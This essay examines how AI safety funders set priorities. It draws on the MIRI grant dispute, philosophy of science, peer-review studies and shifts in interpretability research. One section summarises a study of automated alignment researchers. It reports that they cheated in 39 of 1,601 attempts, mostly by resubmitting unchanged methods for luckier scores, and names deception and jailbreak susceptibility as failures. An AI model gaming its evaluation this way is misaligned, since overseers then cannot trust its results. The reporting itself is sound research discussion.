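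### The dispute over MIRI's grants

In early 2018 a philosopher of science and a defender of Open Philanthropy argued about these questions on an online forum for effective altruists. They were discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was then working on agent foundations and now mainly warns people about superintelligence.

The first grant at issue was for $500,000, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates it to August 2016. Open Philanthropy had carried out an unusually thorough review beforehand. MIRI chose five of its recent papers and results, four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to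 what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year but gave the $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its verdict and thought the field needed people with MIRI's unusual outlook.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was an unnamed but respected machine learning researcher. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

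The critic, who posted as Dunja, was almost certainly Šešelja, since she described herself as a philosopher of science and referred to her own co-authored work on Wegener. She asked what criteria anyone had used to judge MIRI's research promising. Open Philanthropy had told her by email that it relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, which it did not have permission to share. She wanted an open call, a panel of experts, a record of published work, and milestones that a team would have to reach before getting more money. She accepted that risky ideas deserve support. Her example was Wegener's idea, whose promise experts could have assessed long before anyone could confirm it.

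Ben Pace, who helped run a related forum, LessWrong, gave several replies. He said researchers had not agreed on what work in this field should look like, or even stated its questions formally, so a funder could hardly list them in a call for proposals. Machine learning experts could judge whether a method would soon be practical, but not whether it mattered for systems decades away. If a funder advertised a large sum for alignment research, existing teams would describe their present work as alignment. He added that a funder that backed unpopular ideas after long private study would sometimes look foolish to people who had not done that study.

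In response to the point about unstated questions, the critic said that abandoning assessment would mean "anything goes". Not even Kuhn would accept that, the critic argued, because scientists share values even when they interpret them differently. If a field could avoid assessment by calling itself preparadigmatic, any crackpot could do the same.

Some of the critic's figures need correcting. The second grant was more than seven times the first, as she stressed, but it was meant to cover three years rather than one, so the annual amount rose by a factor of two and a half, from $500,000 to $1.25 million. She also compared it with the European Research Council's starting grants of about €1.5 million, which she said pay for a team of five for five years. MIRI received between three and four times as much a year as such a team, a larger gap than the one she pointed out, although its grant was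 meant to cover about half the budget of a whole organisation. She was wrong that the logical induction work had not been peer reviewed, since another participant found that part of it appeared at a refereed conference in 2017.

She was right about the principle. A lack of agreed questions makes assessment harder, but reviewers can still check a proof, ask whether its conditions could ever hold in a real system, and compare the result with what the team said it would do. Open Philanthropy did much of this in 2016 and published several of the reviews with the names removed. That weakens her suggestion that there had been no assessment, but it also shows that an assessment could be published without revealing names. In 2017, however, the decisive reasons were private, so nobody else could test them.

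A funder that relies on one enthusiast may also be misled by chance. Suppose that one competent reviewer in ten would be very enthusiastic about an agenda of little value. A funder that consults a dozen people then has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy had consulted that many the year before and found no one with similar qualifications who was similarly excited. Still, its conclusion was cautious, and a single well-informed enthusiast is a fair reason to think an idea has some chance of great value.

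Pace had a good case against leaving relevance to a panel of machine learning researchers, who might all have assumed that their own methods were the right ones. His point about looking foolish is true but proves little. Suppose that a careful funder of unusual ideas looks mistaken to outsiders in 80 per cent of its grants, and a careless one in 90 per cent. An outsider who thought the two equally likely and then saw one apparent mistake should put the chance that the funder is careless at only 53 per cent. The grant is weak evidence against Open Philanthropy, as Pace thought, but it is no reason to trust the organisation either. He recognised this and gave other reasons for his trust, such as how it hired staff and its leaders' willingness to admit they had changed their minds.

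Neither was a relativist. Pace believed there was a fact about whether MIRI's work would help and that Open Philanthropy was well placed to judge it. But when informed people cannot explain their reasons and outsiders cannot examine them, a community ends up with standards that nobody outside it can criticise, even if all its members believe in objective truth.

### Longino's norms and Chang's pluralism

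Helen Longino thinks that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which people who share them tend not to notice. Objectivity therefore depends on criticism from others. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she gave four norms that a community needs if its members are to correct one another's assumptions. The MIRI dispute shows how a funder might check whether a community meets them.

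| Norm | What members of the community should do | What happened over MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Public venues | Publish criticism as well as results | Open Philanthropy published reviews in 2016 but not the decisive one in 2017 |
| Uptake | Respond to criticism, and sometimes change their minds | Pace argued at length; Open Philanthropy replied briefly; the critic said MIRI never answered her email |
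| Public standards | State standards to which critics can appeal | Open Philanthropy gave conditions for renewal, but the two sides disagreed about whether panels and publications should count |
| Tempered equality | Weigh arguments by their quality and not by the speaker's power | Outsiders could not tell why one reviewer had changed the result |

Longino calls the equality "tempered" because people differ in knowledge, so a community need not give a novice the same weight as an expert. Critics worry about bad faith, since a company could pay people to raise endless doubts about a safety finding and then complain that nobody had responded. But her norm of uptake also applies to the people raising doubts, and those who repeat an objection after receiving a good answer have stopped taking part in the exchange.

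A different objection is that Longino only moves relativism to the level of communities. If knowledge is whatever survives criticism in a well-run community, two well-run communities might reach opposite conclusions. That could happen, but her norms require each community to listen to outsiders, so both would have to answer the disagreement as a criticism, even if they never settled it.

Hasok Chang goes further and wants scientists to actively cultivate rival systems. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) he argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. He thinks that if some of them had kept developing the idea, it might have led them sooner to what chemists now explain by electrons and chemical energy. He argues that tolerating several systems has some benefits, such as insurance in case one fails, and that letting them interact has others. Satellite navigation, for example, combines Newtonian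 orbits, clocks that rely on quantum physics, and corrections from Einstein's theories, although these don't form one consistent picture.

Chang distinguishes pluralism from relativism because pluralists still judge which systems are worth pursuing. Many may be, but not just any, and scientists should work to improve the ones they keep. His historical argument is less secure, since nobody can know what phlogiston theory would have produced if it had lasted longer. It also doesn't tell a funder when to stop adding systems. Eighteenth-century chemistry was cheap, but a funder with money for six of 70 AI safety agendas has to reject most of the systems that Chang might have wanted to keep.

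### Telling pluralism from relativism

The first sign a funder can look for that its variety of standards has not become an excuse is whether a proposal names a finding that would count against it. In 2016 MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than the reviewers had time for. The prediction largely came true and may have been entirely honest. But if reviewers would be unimpressed in either case, their opinion is not evidence of whether MIRI had made progress, and MIRI should have been able to name something else that was.

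Open Philanthropy said that to renew the funding after two years, it would probably want a clearer case for the agenda, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or new benefits of some other kind. The last condition is so loose that an active organisation could hardly fail to meet it. Open Philanthropy could have set a stricter test by naming two or three possible results and saying which of them would end the funding.

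Another sign is whether critics who hold a different model can state the case for the one they criticise. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version of this in 2011, the "ideological Turing test", in which people write as if they held their opponents' view and the opponents try to spot the impostors. Pace did something similar late in the argument, when he restated the critic's point that she wasn't claiming to know Open Philanthropy's strategy was bad, but was asking why everyone acted as though they could know it was good. She replied that this summed it up nicely. A funder could ask two reviewers from different schools to write half a page supporting each other's favourite proposal, and have the applicants mark the results.

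Some models take a long time to learn. Pace said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took three years of writing to convey the main ideas, and then only to a small group. After its long review, Open Philanthropy was still not confident that it fully understood the research. When a sympathetic specialist still doesn't understand an idea after 100 hours, the idea may be too subtle to explain quickly or it may be incoherent, and the funder cannot tell which. The funder can reasonably pay for a better explanation before it pays for the whole agenda.

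It also helps to check whether any rankings hold under every model, as when one proposal dominates another. Theorists and testers should both agree that a theorem with a gap in its proof is worth less than the same theorem with the gap filled, and that the same test at twice the price is a worse buy. Such agreement doesn't refute relativism, since two communities with separate standards might happen to agree. But if reviewers from one school can't name any bad proposal that uses their school's methods, they are probably defending a group rather than applying a standard.

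Finally, standards should change when criticism exposes a fault in them. Open Philanthropy's procedures did change. It records that MIRI's 2019 grant of $2.65 million came from a committee, and by 2025 it was running an open call across 21 areas, much as the critic had wanted. Nothing indicates that her criticism caused these changes. The idea of an open call was also not new, since Open Philanthropy (2017) had reviewed its contribution of $1,186,000 to one that the Future of Life Institute ran in 2015.

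A funder can also change its standards for convenience, dropping a requirement as soon as a favourite applicant fails it rather than in response to a criticism of the requirement. It can guard against this by publishing the reason for the change and applying the new standard to old decisions. If a single excellent review is now enough, applicants who were turned down despite having one deserve to be reconsidered.

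### When shared standards favour what is easy to measure

Too much fear of relativism also causes problems. A funder that insists on one public standard for all agendas will tend to choose one that favours work with frequent, countable results. The 2025 expert survey's question about measurable advances within two years favoured such work. The critic's demand for a publication record might do the same, because a group that spends five years on one hard theorem will look idle beside a group that publishes a new benchmark every spring.

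The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numerical rules less because the rules are accurate than because outsiders distrust the officials. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, developed strict cost–benefit calculations for dams and canals largely in response to powerful opponents. Pace similarly thought that organisations adopt panels when they need to defend their decisions. A private foundation has fewer opponents than the Corps had, so it can support work whose value is hard to prove.

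Karnofsky himself moved in this direction. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had come to rely less on metrics and "feedback loops" when judging how promising an idea was. Without that change, his organisation might never have put much money into AI safety, where there was very little to measure at the time.

But a standard can be public without being numerical. A mathematician can explain in two pages why a theorem matters, and another can write two pages disagreeing. The critic of the MIRI grant mainly wanted to see the reasons, and would have accepted a single publication with a decent impact. She didn't ask Open Philanthropy to count anything. Green-Lowe's argument for written rubrics is more exposed to the danger because he wants scores.

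Slow work still needs milestones, but different ones. A theory team might promise a worked example after one year, a precise statement of the conjecture after two, and after three an outside mathematician's opinion on whether the approach can be extended. These are hard to compare with a benchmark score, but the funder only has to decide whether the team is doing what it said it would. The funder can also set aside a fixed share of its money for slow work so that the team never competes with benchmark projects for renewal.

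### When one funder's model passes for neutral

In a field with one very large funder, shared standards may come from that funder without anybody noticing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support. The four technical advisers it named, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all worked on machine learning. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if developers used deep learning, the method behind today's systems, to build transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also had an intuition that safety research works best when closely tied to the latest machine learning.

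These were reasonable views, and deep learning has since advanced much faster than most people expected. But they depended on one model of the problem, and a reader who saw only "limited potential" might have taken it as a judgment of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for stating the assumption, because readers who expected a different route to advanced AI could see why the conclusion might not apply. It also reported that Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the subject better than the others, or people who find such work promising may be more likely to keep thinking about it.

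More funders would seem to be the natural remedy, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has asked for them. It says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants made by Good Ventures, its largest source of money. If so, one donor's limits are leaving good projects without support. But Coefficient makes these estimates itself, so donors who follow its recommendations add money and avoid Good Ventures' restrictions without reducing the influence of Coefficient's model of the problem.

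The number of names on a list of donors can therefore mislead. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy first, with $15.9 million in total, followed by the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin with $5.4 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $3.4 million. These three have different advisers and procedures, so MIRI did not depend on a single model of the problem. A later gift of $10 million, reported in MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), is harder to classify because it came from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded and funded Good Ventures. His personal gift may reflect a different judgement from that of the staff who advise his foundation, but the money comes from the same fortune.

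A large funder can address this without waiting for rivals by giving a few people who reject its model their own budgets, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its recommenders. It would agree not to overrule them unless a project might do serious harm. The funder would still choose the dissenters, however, and might pick agreeable ones. It could let critics of its last funding round nominate some of them, which would at least bring in people whose objections it had not already grown comfortable with.

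## Checking priorities against results

A funder should eventually check whether it ranked proposals and divided its budget well. To do this, it needs to know whether its grantees did good work, whether the proposals it ranked highly did better than those it ranked lower, and what would have happened without its money.

### Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an open competition for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. It funded 37 projects, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* assessed the results about a year and a half into the projects.

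Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence the selection and help the field grow. Its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four eventually received grants. As a rough sign of the field's growth, Open Philanthropy cited 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. But it thought its money had added relatively little to this growth, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

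About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is encouraging for the weakest funded proposals, but Open Philanthropy gave no matching figure for the other 29. That figure would help show whether the panel could tell better proposals from worse ones, which would be the case if nearly all of the 29 went fairly well but not if only about three quarters did.

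The review also sorted projects into groups, mostly with low confidence. Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It probably wouldn't have funded the six on policy and strategy. Another eight were by people in the effective altruism movement who would probably have done similar work anyway, and two were for training programmes. At least eight projects were in none of these groups.

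Open Philanthropy could not tell which projects its money had made possible, because without it the institute might have reduced other grants rather than dropping any. It also avoided naming most projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check whether the four it liked best met its expectations. Daniel Dewey, one of the two staff members whose judgements it reported, had helped to run the competition.

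The review's most useful finding was that Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some applicants' proposals address AI safety in name only, while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. Counting papers would not reveal this problem, because such researchers may publish a lot.

### Whether scores predict results

AI safety has had too few grants to test whether reviewers can predict success, but medical research has had enough. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to more publications and citations, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' track records.

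Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data. Many of the grants had scores too poor to win funding today, so they kept only the 102,740 in the best 20 per cent. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

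The two studies are compatible if reviewers recognise weak applications more reliably than the very best, as the research on their agreement suggests. Even within the best 20 per cent, scores predicted results slightly. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point went with an average difference of 0.13 publications and 9.6 citations. A ten-point difference therefore went with about 96 citations, compared with a median of about 128 per grant. An agency making thousands of grants might gain from such a difference, but a funder making 20 would hardly notice it among the much larger differences between individual projects. Part of the difference may also be an artefact, because newer grants tended to have better scores and newer papers tend to get more citations.

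Neither study could include applications that the NIH rejected, so nobody knows how much good work the reviewers turned away. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in AI safety, because researchers may cite a test hundreds of times while no company uses it.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. The 43 ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety. Human experts wrote 19 of the 43, and an AI system wrote the other 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

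| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects were carried out, the AI system's ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower, but with so few projects, the difference could be due to chance. The system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the ideas of current AI systems. The result still matters to funders because human experts gave the original scores, and they overrated a whole class of proposals by one to two points.

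Reviewers may have predicted individual human ideas poorly even though the averages were stable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Si and colleagues found that the scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. Some of this weakness must come from noise. If both sets of averages had a reliability of 0.6, which is within the range for the Norwegian funders, the correlation would be only about 0.6 even if reviewers were right about every idea's underlying quality.

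The reviewers' comments suggest another cause. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would be effective and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see whether the method was effective, and they noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that few had mentioned earlier. A funder can reduce this problem by asking reviewers to judge separately how valuable the result would be if the project worked and how likely it is to work.

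Even in hindsight, many safety grants have no reliable score to compare with the prediction. The researchers in Sempere's experiment still disagreed about the value of nine grants four years after Open Philanthropy made them.

### Why researchers and funders change course

Funders can also learn from researchers who give up an agenda they once favoured. Some researchers may do so because they have evidence that its methods don't work. Others may do so because their strategy has changed or because they now expect AI to develop on a different timetable, and these reasons don't count against the methods.

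Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the clearest evidence. Like much of the field, it had invested heavily in *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people could understand. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. They compared the features with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the network's activity.

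The team had expected the autoencoder to do better on requests in unfamiliar disguises, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should be less affected by accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Detectors using a handful of autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder did help the team notice a flaw in its data: only the harmless examples had included questions.

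This result was one of several reasons the team changed course. Other groups had found similar problems, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Smith and colleagues therefore gave basic work on autoencoders a lower priority. They said they might return to it if researchers made significant progress on the main flaws or found a particularly important and tractable direction.

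Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the probe at this task. He thought the result was evidence more about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders, and that researchers had been choosing unsuitable tasks. The DeepMind team partly agreed, and said it was now more confused about whether an ideal autoencoder should have won. But it thought that if the tools were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a network had reason to change their minds. He had less reason to change his own, because he had never needed that much from autoencoders.

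The team based this decision on evidence, but its strategy determined what counted as evidence. The team assumed that a tool that would eventually help with ambitious problems should already be useful. Later in 2025 it applied this assumption to its whole programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this selects for whatever improves the measurement rather than what helps people understand the system. More comparisons with linear probes won't settle that dispute, because it is about strategy. The narrower doubt about autoencoders has since grown stronger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered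 only 9 per cent of them.

At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders announced that the research directions they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that they no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. Outsiders could not assess these results because MIRI had kept most of the work private. In early 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and politicians had become more willing to listen. Unlike the earlier decision, this one was based on timing and strategy rather than disappointing results. A theorist with more optimistic forecasts could accept everything MIRI said about timing and still think the mathematics worth doing.

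ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme without any test of the programme's methods. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for machine learning research that would help AI systems use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA had designed a special review procedure for the grant, but it stopped the selection after the 1 October application deadline and never made the award.

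In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that the last four or five leading AI systems had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He also thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant. When he told colleagues this, one asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

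Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions mathematically, but she writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and has moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools.

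ARIA made the change for reasons of timing and strategy. Nobody had found that safety proofs don't work, and ARIA increased its spending on the tools for producing them. A funder would therefore be wrong to treat the cancelled grant as evidence against formal methods. ARIA's *Funded projects* also marks several theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's, but these grants may have closed simply because their terms ended.

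### When everyone takes the same test

Comparisons are much easier when researchers agree in advance on what counts as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, relied on such agreement to compare AI systems with people. The study, published in August by a group mostly based at Anthropic, covered ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, giving in to jailbreaks and exploiting flaws in a stated goal.

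For each failure, five copies of an automated researcher built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small AI system for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure, and the automated researchers used the scores to plan their next attempts. The program rejected any method that significantly reduced the system's general knowledge, mathematical skill or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues hid one more safety test from the automated researchers, and also examined the best methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

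For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but could not see how it performed and then revise it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them on the same tests.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained system and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. The best automated methods also helped on the hidden tests and on systems up to 4.7 times as large.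 Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no difference to their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the automated researchers could learn from their failures. They also note that the winning method was the best of roughly 150, so its score overstates its quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with 3 points for the best of four human ideas. This effect is much too small to explain the gap on deception, but the automated researchers' ability to try again could explain much of it. The human group also may not have included the strongest researchers.

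A blog version of the study omits the limit to well-characterised failures, saying in its title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The limit matters because the method depends on a test that can expose a bad remedy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such test. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly believe that they had succeeded. Even with good tests and monitoring, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

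Once people have specified a failure, they can use a shared test to rank remedies for it, even those from schools that otherwise disagree. But the ranking still depends on how the test's designers combine the results. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which favours methods that improve results on every test. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 43 per cent, while one that closes 50 per cent on each scores 50. With an ordinary average, the first method would rank higher, with 63 per cent.

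Such a test can't rank the failures themselves. If one method closes 85 per cent of the gap on deception and another closes 40 per cent on privacy violations, the first isn't necessarily more valuable. The percentages depend on how hard each set of tests is, and they don't measure how much damage either failure would do. Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and plausible in deployed systems. They warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, in which case an automated researcher has nothing to improve.

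The study also gives funders a reason to reconsider neglectedness. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. If automated work on measurable failures remains this cheap, extra money for human researchers may do more good when they look for unknown failures or build trustworthy tests. The low cost does not show that measurable failures matter less.

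### A procedure for reviewing priorities

A funder that wants to learn from its choices has to record what it expects when it makes the grants, because past expectations are hard to remember accurately. It should keep the reviewers' original scores for every proposal, including the ones it rejects, and add two or three predictions with probabilities for each grant. The predictions should give separate probabilities for the team getting a result and for anyone using it.

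The funder should then make sure its recorded predictions can't be changed. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had to describe each method before testing it and could not change the description afterwards. Si and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before collecting results. A funder that can't publish its predictions could leave a dated copy with an outside organisation.

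It also needs a review date, which should be soon after the predicted result is due, and a list of events that would bring the review forward. ARIA's experience suggests including unexpectedly fast progress in AI. For the hypothetical test of hacking ability and theorem about safe behaviour, the record might look like this:

| Recorded with the grant | Test of hacking ability | Theorem about learning |
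|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70% chance that a second team gets a similar score from the same system | 30% chance that the theorem covers a network in use |
| Review date | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| Evidence that would lower its rank | The two teams' scores differ widely | The proof needs conditions that no practical training method meets |
| Timing that would lower its rank | Another group releases an equally good test first | AI systems start to prove similar theorems without specialist help |
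| Strategy that would lower its rank | Companies stop using such tests to decide on releases | The funder decides to support only work that companies can use within 3 years |
| What would restore its rank | A new version gives consistent scores | Someone proves the result under weaker conditions |

Before making a grant's renewal depend on a milestone, the funder should work out whether the result would change its decision. Suppose it thinks an agenda has a 50 per cent chance of being promising, and that a promising agenda would reach the milestone within two years 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an unpromising one. The funder should then raise its estimate to 75 per cent if the team reaches the milestone and lower it to 33 per cent if not. If it would renew the grant in either case, it should choose a different milestone or acknowledge that its decision doesn't depend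 on one.

When the date arrives, someone who did not recommend the grant should judge the results, preferably without seeing the original scores. The reviewer should look at both high-ranked and low-ranked grants, and at some rejected proposals that were funded elsewhere. If the funder used a lottery to choose among proposals near the funding cutoff, comparing the winners and losers of that lottery is even better, because they differ only by chance. When a team has missed its target, the reviewer should also ask, as Lakatos would have, whether it has revised its plan in a way that leads to new predictions or has only explained the failure away.

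AI safety funders are unlikely to learn quickly whether their scores predict success. A funder would need about 1,000 grants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 grants, more than the Alignment Project made in its only round. Funders could reach such numbers sooner by recording predictions in the same form and pooling them.

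Specific predictions give earlier feedback, though a single round can still mislead. If a funder gives each of 20 independent projects a 60 per cent chance of success, it should expect 12 to succeed. Even if those estimates are accurate, eight or fewer will succeed about 6 per cent of the time. After such a round, the funder should look for a common cause, such as one overly optimistic reviewer or an assumption that many of the failed projects shared, before changing its priorities.

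When a funder changes a ranking, it should record whether the reason was evidence, timing or strategy. Anyone who later considers a similar proposal will then know whether the earlier work failed, arrived too late or no longer suited the funder's plans.
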